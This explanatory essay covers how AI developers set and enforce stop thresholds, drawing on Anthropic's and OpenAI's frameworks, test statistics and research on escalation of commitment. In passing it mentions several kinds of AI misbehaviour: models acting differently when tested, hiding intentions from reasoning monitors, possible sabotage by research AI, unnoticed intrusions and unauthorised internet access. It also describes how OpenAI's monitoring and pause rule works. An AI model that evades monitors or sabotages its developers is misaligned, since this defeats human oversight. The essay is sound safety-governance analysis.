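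Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, without asking how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example when few attackers could get access to the model. It can also make them inconsistent, because a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

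A company can choose optimistic numbers. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds create an incentive to produce low estimates, which is one reason they want the thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them. Working backwards doesn't remove the incentive, since a company could still assume that there are only five attackers. But if it publishes that assumption before training the model, outsiders can dispute it, and the company doesn't yet know which release a stricter assumption would block.

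Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about their content. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them and that authorities should be able to enforce them. Most also wanted companies to tell the public about a breach, but they did not agree on what else a company should do after one. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them.

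Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more specific in their 2025 recommendations on "intolerable" AI risks. They proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They advised companies to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, leave a margin of safety, and accept the burden of showing that a system is safe. They also wanted developers to compare a model with a suitable base case to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.

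If a company uses its competitors' latest models as the base case, it may find that each new model adds only a little risk, even as the total grows every year. Anthropic avoids this in one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds by giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the base case.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic has found it much harder to define a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such automation could make every other danger arrive faster than people can prepare. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases.

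In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Much of this doubling must plausibly come from automating research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold improvement.

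This test is demanding because AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall. Better research doesn't immediately produce more chips, so if computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times.

The threshold was less clear in February 2026, when it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the rate of progress.

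The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic to estimate how much its researchers' output had grown. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the threshold may not have been met, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

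The April wording still caused a problem because Anthropic had compared the rate of progress only with what it would expect without AI's help. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so human researchers alone would advance at half their former speed, but AI brings them back to full speed. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before.

Anthropic decided in July that this should not count. Progress could stay steady indefinitely if the slowdown from other causes continued to cancel out AI's contribution. The rate of progress must now also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In April, Anthropic required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. Since July, that outcome has had to seem likely.

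The reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But a lab whose AI makes up for a slowdown in human research depends heavily on that AI and is vulnerable to sabotage by it, even if progress looks normal. Both changes also made the threshold harder to reach, and the company bound by them wrote them. In August, Anthropic announced that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident of this than before.

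Clearer wording doesn't provide better evidence. In February, Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. By then, models were scoring too well on most of its tests of autonomous work for the tests to reveal much. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a no. Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out the threshold required more subjective judgment than it would like.

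When it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic still believed that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeats of the analysis, the result was 2 or more. A company that compares the best estimate with a threshold of 2 would conclude that the threshold had not been met, but a company that has to rule out a doubling could not.

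The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Including expectations in a threshold is useful because it can take many months to observe that a year's progress has doubled, and Anthropic admitted that it had sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the threshold then depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can't easily check.

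### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a higher threshold for the same danger. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Critics object that nobody can measure either of these. The framework has no test for a superhuman researcher. It gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, but it has no general method for deciding whether two improvements are equivalent, and it doesn't define "several" months. Even the better-studied trends are uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model every 4.5 to 14.3 months or so (95% range). If the normal rate is uncertain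 by a factor of three, it may be hard to tell whether a lab has exceeded it by a factor of five.

The second criterion would also apply very late. If "several" means six months, OpenAI would have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years before reaching the threshold. The framework does have a lower "High" level for self-improvement, which requires safeguards earlier. But that level depends on whether a model helps researchers as much as a capable human assistant would, which is no easier to measure.

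One proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon on METR's scale has reached two months of work, or roughly 330 working hours. This threshold is much clearer, and public models will reach it in about 13 months if time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months from today's 27 hours. But METR already struggles to measure how long people need for its longest tasks, and doing so for hundreds of two-month tasks would be far harder. A developer that adopted the threshold would have to start building the test now.

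### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

A threshold can require a response once there is good evidence of danger, or as soon as the developer can no longer show that the model is safe. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted the second approach. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted.

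Under the policy in force in the spring of 2025, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the model needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic first used these protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore added filters against requests for such help and tightened security for the weights, describing the step as precautionary and provisional. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, on help with making a dangerous virus: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".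 OpenAI applied a similar standard to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The precaution was a fairly small burden for Anthropic because it had prepared the protections, the filters covered a narrow set of topics, and the release went ahead. The same standard would be far more burdensome if it required a long halt. As models improve, it becomes harder to show that they are far from a threshold, so a company that halted whenever it could not prove safety might eventually have to halt every project. People who think superhuman AI is too dangerous to build may welcome that. For everyone else, it makes sense to add safeguards on the basis of doubt alone but to require more evidence for a long halt.

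Obsolete criticised Anthropic for a different reason. In 2023, the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed out that its current one defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy didn't include the detailed warning tests. So when Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, outsiders had no agreed test to check the claim against.

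### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple way to judge a test that finds no failures. If a system completes *n* independent runs without failing, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule of three, as statisticians call it, follows from the chance that a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* runs without failing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

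A developer therefore needs 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total.

The rule makes it hard to prove a widely used system safe by testing alone. Suppose an AI agent will carry out a million tasks a year, and its developer will tolerate an average of one serious failure a year. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes three million test runs without a serious failure, three times as many as it will carry out in its first year. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years, so aviation engineers have to calculate the risk instead.

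One alternative is to test for a milder event that usually comes before the harm and happens more often, such as an attempt to get around a restriction. Another is to release the system in stages and treat each stage as a test for the next. Both methods work only if the developer notices the failures. For example, Anthropic's April intrusions would have counted as clean runs for three months because the company hadn't noticed them.

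The runs also have to resemble real use and cover varied tasks. Running the same ten tasks 3,000 times each produces 30,000 runs but little evidence about how the model handles other tasks. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from runs without failures.

### What each failure adds

When failures are rare, a failure is more informative than a clean run. Suppose an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 runs and an acceptable one fails once in 10,000, and the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe. In 1,000 test runs, an unsafe system has about a 37% chance of failing exactly once, and an acceptable one has about a 9% chance. Seeing exactly one failure is therefore roughly four times as likely if the system is unsafe, which raises the developer's estimate from 5% to about 18%. The table shows the result for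 other numbers of failures and other starting beliefs.

| Failures in 1,000 runs (illustration) | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 | 4% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 68% | 91% |
| 3 | 80% | 96% | 99% |

A second failure in 1,000 runs raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 18% to 68%. Each failure multiplies the odds by ten, because an unsafe system fails ten times as often as a safe one. It takes about 2,600 clean runs to cancel out one failure.

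The starting belief also makes a large difference. A single failure leaves a confident developer at 4% and a worried one at 50%. A developer that chooses its starting belief after seeing the failure can reach almost any conclusion it likes. Developers should therefore write the number down before the test, preferably with estimates from people who don't benefit from the release.

The example also assumes only two possible failure rates. A real system might fail once in 3,000 runs, and some failures are much worse than others. A developer can consider more rates and count severe failures separately, but it then has to make more judgments in advance.

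### Set the stop level from the costs of the two errors

When a developer should stop depends on both these percentages and the losses from two possible errors, stopping needlessly and missing a danger. Under the same break-even rule that applies to a launch, the developer should stop when the chance that the system is unsafe is greater than the loss from a needless stop divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors.

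If the two errors are equally bad, the stop level is 50%, and a developer whose starting estimate is 5% should stop after two failures in 1,000 runs. In the earlier launch illustration, the stop level was 9.1%, so one failure is enough.

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the stop level is a 1% chance that the system is unsafe. After 1,000 clean runs that chance is still 2%, so the developer would need about 1,830 clean runs before going ahead.

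People who disagree about whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety therefore disagree largely about how bad each error is. Someone who wants to wait for proof of danger treats a needless halt as about as bad as a missed danger, or worse, while someone who wants proof of safety considers a missed danger far worse.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's threshold in November. If the 32 results out of 100 represent a 32% chance that AI had already doubled the rate of progress, responding was justified as long as missing the acceleration would have done more than about twice as much harm as a needless response. A lower probability is enough to justify a partial response, such as closer monitoring, because it does less harm than a halt if it proves needless.

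### Look at the results as they arrive

A developer can decide before a test ends. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a way for inspectors of American military supplies to check items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

After each run, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the system were unsafe than if it were acceptable. The tester halts the system if this ratio rises to an upper limit, clears the system if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues testing. If α is the acceptable chance of halting a good system and β the acceptable chance of clearing a bad one, the limits are approximately:

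halt at (1 − β)/α, clear at β/(1 − α)

With both error chances set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. In the failure example, the tester would clear a system after about 3,270 runs without a failure, or halt it if two failures occurred within the first 1,840 runs. A system that failed once would need to reach about 5,830 runs in total without a second failure to be cleared. Testing an acceptable system takes roughly 4,000 runs on average, compared with about 6,300 for a fixed-length test that keeps both error chances below 5%.

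Wald's limits control how often the tester makes each mistake, but they don't account for the starting belief or the costs. For a developer that starts with a 5% belief that the system is unsafe, a ratio of 19 raises that belief to 50%. The developer in the launch illustration should stop at 9.1%, so it should halt at a ratio of 1.9. A single failure in the first 1,840 runs would then trigger a halt. An acceptable system has about a 17% chance of failing that early, so the developer would have to accept more needless halts.

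Checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If that chance is 5% for a single look at the data, it rises to about 14% over five looks. Clinical trials often deal with this by using boundaries that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979. With five looks, researchers can stop at the first only if the result would have at most about a 5 in a million chance of arising by luck. This threshold rises to roughly 1 in 800 at the second look and 4% at the last, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%.

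These boundaries suit a developer that wants to end its safety tests early and release a model, because early results are unreliable and a mistaken release may be irreversible. They are a poor guide for deciding when to halt a system that may be doing harm, because at the first look they would require the developer to continue unless the evidence of danger was overwhelming. Committees that monitor clinical trials often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and AI developers have the same reason to do so.

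In 1989, researchers halted part of an American trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so if the researchers had measured only that, they would have considered the treatment a success. A developer that relies on a stand-in for harm can make the same mistake.

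A developer also has to decide in advance how to treat earlier failures after a repair. If it fixes a fault and tests the system again, it can reasonably give the old failure less weight, since the system has changed. But a developer that resets the count after every failure will eventually get a test with no failures. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without failing. If the repairs achieve nothing, the chance of passing at least one of three such tests is 75%.

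## Make sure the decision is taken when the threshold is reached

The people in charge of a project may carry on even after tests show that it has reached its stop threshold. They may doubt the result, ask for another month or change the threshold. Researchers have studied this behaviour since the 1970s, mostly in business and war, and some of their findings on how to prevent it apply to AI companies.

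### Why people stay with a failing project

Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested whether responsibility for the first decision makes this worse. 240 business students played a senior finance executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

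Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it, on average, about $13 million of the new money. The other groups all averaged less than $10 million. Staw argued that people keep investing to justify their first choice.

Later experiments only partly support this. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 400 people online.

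| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Average given to that division, 1976 ($ million) | Average in the 2025 replication ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, badly | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| The participant, well | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Someone else, badly | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Someone else, well | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In both experiments, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But people in the replication gave less after bad results than after good ones, as a sensible investor would. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the more promising division. Unlike Staw, they did not ask participants to explain their first choice in writing, a step that may have made Staw's students feel more bound by that choice.

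It therefore seems doubtful that people usually respond to bad news by investing more. There is somewhat better evidence that the person who chose a project will back it more than a newcomer would. In the 2025 replication, the difference between the two after bad results was $1.4 million out of $20 million.

Money already spent also affects people's decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine that they ran an airline and had invested $10 million in a plane that radar could not detect. In the scenario, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one when the project was 90% complete. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish their own plane. Of another 60 people, who were asked whether they would spend $1 million on starting such a plane, only ten said yes.

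People who had already invested also rated the plane's chance of success higher, at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. If the same happens in AI labs, a team's confidence in its own model comes partly from the work it has put in, and the developer should get its risk estimates from people outside the team.

In another of these experiments, people turned down a bargain because it would have made an earlier purchase look wasteful. They imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offered them a better press for $10,000. If the $200,000 had gone on trucks, 77% would have bought the press, but only 53% would have done so if it had gone on a new press of their own, although the offer promised the same percentage improvement. A lab that has just trained an expensive model may be similarly reluctant to replace it with a safer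 one.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. They sold season tickets to a university theatre, randomly assigning buyers to pay the full price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average, and both discount groups used 3.3. The difference was barely significant, with only 54 people, and it disappeared over the last five plays.

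The airline company's plane was almost finished, which may have mattered more than the money already spent. Boehne and Paese (2000) varied the two separately and found that nearness to completion affected the decision, while past spending hardly did. A developer should therefore expect the most resistance to a halt near the end of a training run or just before a launch, and schedule its most important tests before then.

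A 2012 meta-analysis of more than three decades of research found that personal responsibility and past spending both increase escalation on average. But the participants in Staw's experiment were not risking a career or a company, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios and very few tested responsibility when the decisions had real consequences.

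### Shoreham: escalation by a whole organisation

In 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier near New York City, announced that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham. It expected to spend about $75 million and finish in 1973. When the company gave up in 1989, the plant had cost more than $5 billion and had never operated commercially.

Jerry Ross and Barry Staw concluded in 1993 that different forces had kept the Shoreham project going at different times. At first the plant looked like a good investment, because demand for electricity was growing fast. As costs rose, managers had their own reputations to protect. Eventually the company had tied so much of its money and political standing to the plant that stopping threatened the company itself.

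After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. The local county decided in 1983 that residents could not safely evacuate that part of Long Island, and refused to take part in any plan. The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power.

An organisation can get into this position without ever counting money already spent. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $3 billion and managers always expect to finish it for another $1 billion. At each review, they correctly ignore past spending and decide to continue. If the forecast is wrong every time, they will have spent $5 billion after five reviews. A developer can protect itself by also limiting how often its forecasts may fail. For example, it could require an outside review after a model misses its second deadline for passing a safety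 test.

Replacing the lighting company's chairman in 1984 didn't solve the problem. The new chairman also kept trying to open the plant, because the company still couldn't afford to stop. It finally stopped when New York State agreed to take the plant for $1 and let the company recover much of its loss through higher electricity prices.

One case chosen because it ended badly can't show how often persistence succeeds. The Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire also ran far over budget, met opposition to its evacuation plans and helped to bankrupt its main owner, but it opened in 1990 and has produced electricity for decades. Shoreham's managers could reasonably have hoped for the same, which is why an organisation needs a limit that doesn't depend on how hopeful its managers are.

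### Gambling for resurrection

A leader can also have a rational reason to continue a failing project. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed what they called "gambling for resurrection" by leaders who expect to lose office if they lose a war. Such a leader has little to fear from a bigger defeat but might stay in office if the war turns around. Fighting on may therefore be the leader's best choice even when it is terrible for the country.

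Suppose that stopping an AI project now would cost the company 20. Continuing has a 10% chance of gaining 50 and a 90% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 85, so the company should stop. But if the board will dismiss the chief executive after any failure, including a halt, then stopping means certain dismissal, while continuing gives the chief executive a 10% chance of keeping the job.

The chief executive's decision depends on the chance of keeping the job after a halt, not on the size of the loss, so the chief executive would continue even if failure cost the company 1,000. If the board raised that chance above 10%, a chief executive who cared only about keeping the job would stop.

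This suggests that boards should be lenient about halts, but an executive who will never suffer for a failed project has less reason to be careful about starting one. The board can reduce this problem by judging the decision to start a project separately from the decision to stop it. It can criticise an executive for launching a reckless project and still reward them for stopping it at the agreed threshold.

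Companies in trouble have the same incentive, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A developer that is running out of money or falling far behind its competitors may gain from a risky release that a healthier company would refuse. Its managers are then poorly placed to decide alone whether it has reached a stop threshold.

### Which remedies work

Teaching people about sunk costs seems to do little to change their decisions. Arkes and Blumer asked economics students who had studied sunk costs that term which of two ski trips they would take. About a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, and the share was similar among psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

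Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them, and judging people on how well they had made the decision, whatever the result.

A target fixed in advance helps because people choose it before they have a failure to explain away. But people can follow a limit too rigidly. Chip Heath showed in 1995 that people who set themselves a budget may quit once they have spent it, even when continuing would be worthwhile. A developer can tolerate stopping too early if the halt is short and someone reviews it quickly.

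Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports giving the decision to someone who didn't start the project. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. A field test in another organisation supported separating the first decision from later ones, but only under some conditions. It found no benefit from reducing the risk of failure, so the case for making failure less threatening rests more on laboratory studies.

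Changing the decider is also an uncertain remedy. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of a database of replications, lists a 2022 study of it as having mixed results. People also become more committed to a choice they preferred but didn't make, so a successor who shares the founder's enthusiasm may behave much like the founder. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* adds that people persist more with goals they set themselves than with goals they inherit. The ideal decider is therefore someone who neither started the project nor wanted it, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

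Automatic triggers remove some of the discretion. In 1979, Joel Brockner, Myron Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin found that people quit a losing investment sooner if each payment required a new decision than if payments continued automatically until they chose to stop. A developer can apply this by giving every training run or trial an end date, so it stops unless someone outside the team approves an extension.

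American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide whether to act. The rule works smoothly because everyone can see the index. An AI developer can use a similar rule for events that a computer can record, such as a model gaining unauthorised internet access, but not for a threshold that takes weeks of expert judgment to assess.

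### What AI companies promise about halting

Nearly all the published safety frameworks depend on the company stopping itself. In 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level if the company could not reduce the danger.

These promises look weaker when judged on precision. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the companies had adequately specified the capability levels at which they would pause development.

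The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained a condition for halting, while SaferAI assessed how well the company had defined its commitments. A promise to halt if risks become unacceptable meets METR's criterion, but it lets managers decide what is unacceptable later, when they have a nearly finished model and a launch date.

The frameworks are vague, but they sometimes affect what companies do. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model in August 2026, its framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Both companies could meet the requirement by doing more engineering,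 and could expect to carry on afterwards.

The people who decide are usually too close to the project. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. GovAI reports that a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

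Anthropic's most independent check applies only when the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the existing risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. Requiring their approval comes closer to having a separate decider, but it would be more useful if the trust also had to approve decisions to continue after a model crossed a threshold.

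### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 is the clearest example of a trigger that takes effect before senior managers can argue about it. It begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

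OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause.

A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it, in addition to any delay in detection. In that hour, an agent that already has a stolen password could copy a great deal of data. For the most serious breaches, it would be safer to suspend the activity at once and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart it.

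The rule includes several of the remedies. OpenAI fixed the limit in advance, and staff can stop without proof of danger. They also have less reason to fear blame, because the company expects them to pause when they are unsure. The teams that respond include safety and security staff as well as the researchers whose work is at stake. But OpenAI has not said publicly who decides if the researchers are certain an alarm is false and the security team is not.

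The word "expected" also leaves some room for discretion. Fortune describes the new procedures more firmly, as calling for an immediate pause. The difference will matter when an alarm interrupts an important run shortly before a deadline. OpenAI could settle the question by having software suspend the run when the 30 minutes are up, unless two named people from different teams have recorded why the alarm is false.

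The rule can't help with activity that nobody monitors. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

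Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a further weakness, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect why the model acts as it does. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

False alarms could make staff less likely to follow the rule. Suppose they receive 20 highest-priority alarms a month and only one is real. After a few months they will have seen dozens of false alarms and may start clearing new ones after only a quick look. OpenAI can test for this by staging realistic breaches without warning and checking whether the teams pause. It should also count how often they clear an alarm that later proves real.

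### The history of Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework. It promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, and described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The policy always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to make the case for regulation to the American government.

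The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding. GovAI says that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. The 2024 change was arguably more important, because several companies were racing to build similar models and one of them was quite likely to meet the new condition.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge. It promised to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did, but turned many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

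In April 2026, Anthropic added a note clarifying that it may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. It didn't need a policy to have that freedom, so the note mainly corrected any impression that it had ruled out pausing. Anthropic halted some training later that year, so a company can choose to pause without being required to. But if Anthropic doesn't pause, outsiders can no longer point to a promise that it would.

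Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

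Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards were more than one company could achieve alone. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

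The old policy also gave a company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because it might then have to pay for very costly safeguards or even pause. Not declaring it could mislead the public about the risk.

Suppose that declaring that a threshold has been reached would cost a company 50 in delays. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost it 200. Keeping quiet therefore costs 40 on average, which is less than 50, so the company keeps quiet. If declaring cost only 10, the company would declare.

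In effect, Anthropic chose to reduce a company's loss from declaring that it has reached a threshold. Another solution is to make keeping quiet riskier. With the same numbers, if independent testers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a company that kept quiet would lose 100 on average, so it would declare the threshold even if the loss from declaring stayed the same. The incentive problem is a good argument against letting a company judge its own thresholds, but a weaker one for removing the consequences of crossing them.

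Later events are consistent with Anthropic's argument but prove little. Version 3.0 attached no pause to the threshold for automated AI research, only a commitment to pursue relevant goals from the public list. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It might have taken longer to say so if that had required a halt. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong legal reasons not to hide important facts.

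The main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. While the pledge was in force, such a release would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would also have shown convincingly that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. A report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway is unlikely to cause the same reaction.

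Critics also worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. Some people have lost confidence in Anthropic's remaining promises, and some argue that it should push harder for regulation if it thinks only collective action will work. The new reports don't fully answer these concerns, because Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

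In their analysis for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first saw the change rather negatively but warmed to it as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a pledge it would not follow, or to use the escape clause and argue that its models add little risk. They also value the reports, which cover models used only inside the company. They think whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

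Their argument for honesty shows persuasively that a pledge nobody intends to keep has little value, but Anthropic's experience with its weapons filters suggests that the company worked harder when a launch depended on the result. Losing the pledge matters most if it would have had the same effect at higher levels, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

### When a rule binds and when someone rewrites it

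In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government can do better by following a rule than by making the best decision each time. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and says it will not build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, defences become worth the cost. People can foresee this, so they build the houses.

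AI companies face the same problem. If customers and investors expect a developer to find a reason to continue past the threshold, they will build their businesses around its next model. Stopping will then do more harm than it would have done if they had expected the developer to stop. A rule that people expect the company to keep can prevent some of this dependence. It also protects against a series of small exceptions that each look reasonable alone.

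Discretion helps when the rule didn't anticipate the situation. The crew at Willow Run were right to brake after V1, because their aircraft could not take off. A stop threshold should allow for such cases, but the person who wants to continue shouldn't grant the exception.

A stop rule works only if it is harder to change than to follow. On 4 January 2016, China began to close its stock markets for the day whenever an index of leading shares fell 7%. The rule closed the markets that day and again on 7 January, and the regulator suspended it that evening. Some people thought the rule had made the falls worse by encouraging traders to sell before trading stopped, so the regulator may have been right to suspend it. But a developer whose rule has just halted its most valuable project will also find arguments that the rule was badly designed, and some may be correct.

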